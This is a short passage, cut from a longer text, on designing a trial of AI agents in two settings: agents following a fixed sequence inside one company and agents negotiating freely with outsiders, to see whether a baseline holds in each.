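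One company's results might not apply to another, so the trial should run at least twice, once with agents that follow a fixed sequence inside a single company and once with agents that negotiate freely with outsiders. The critics' argument is weakest in the first setting and strongest in the second, so a baseline could be worthwhile in one and fail in the other.
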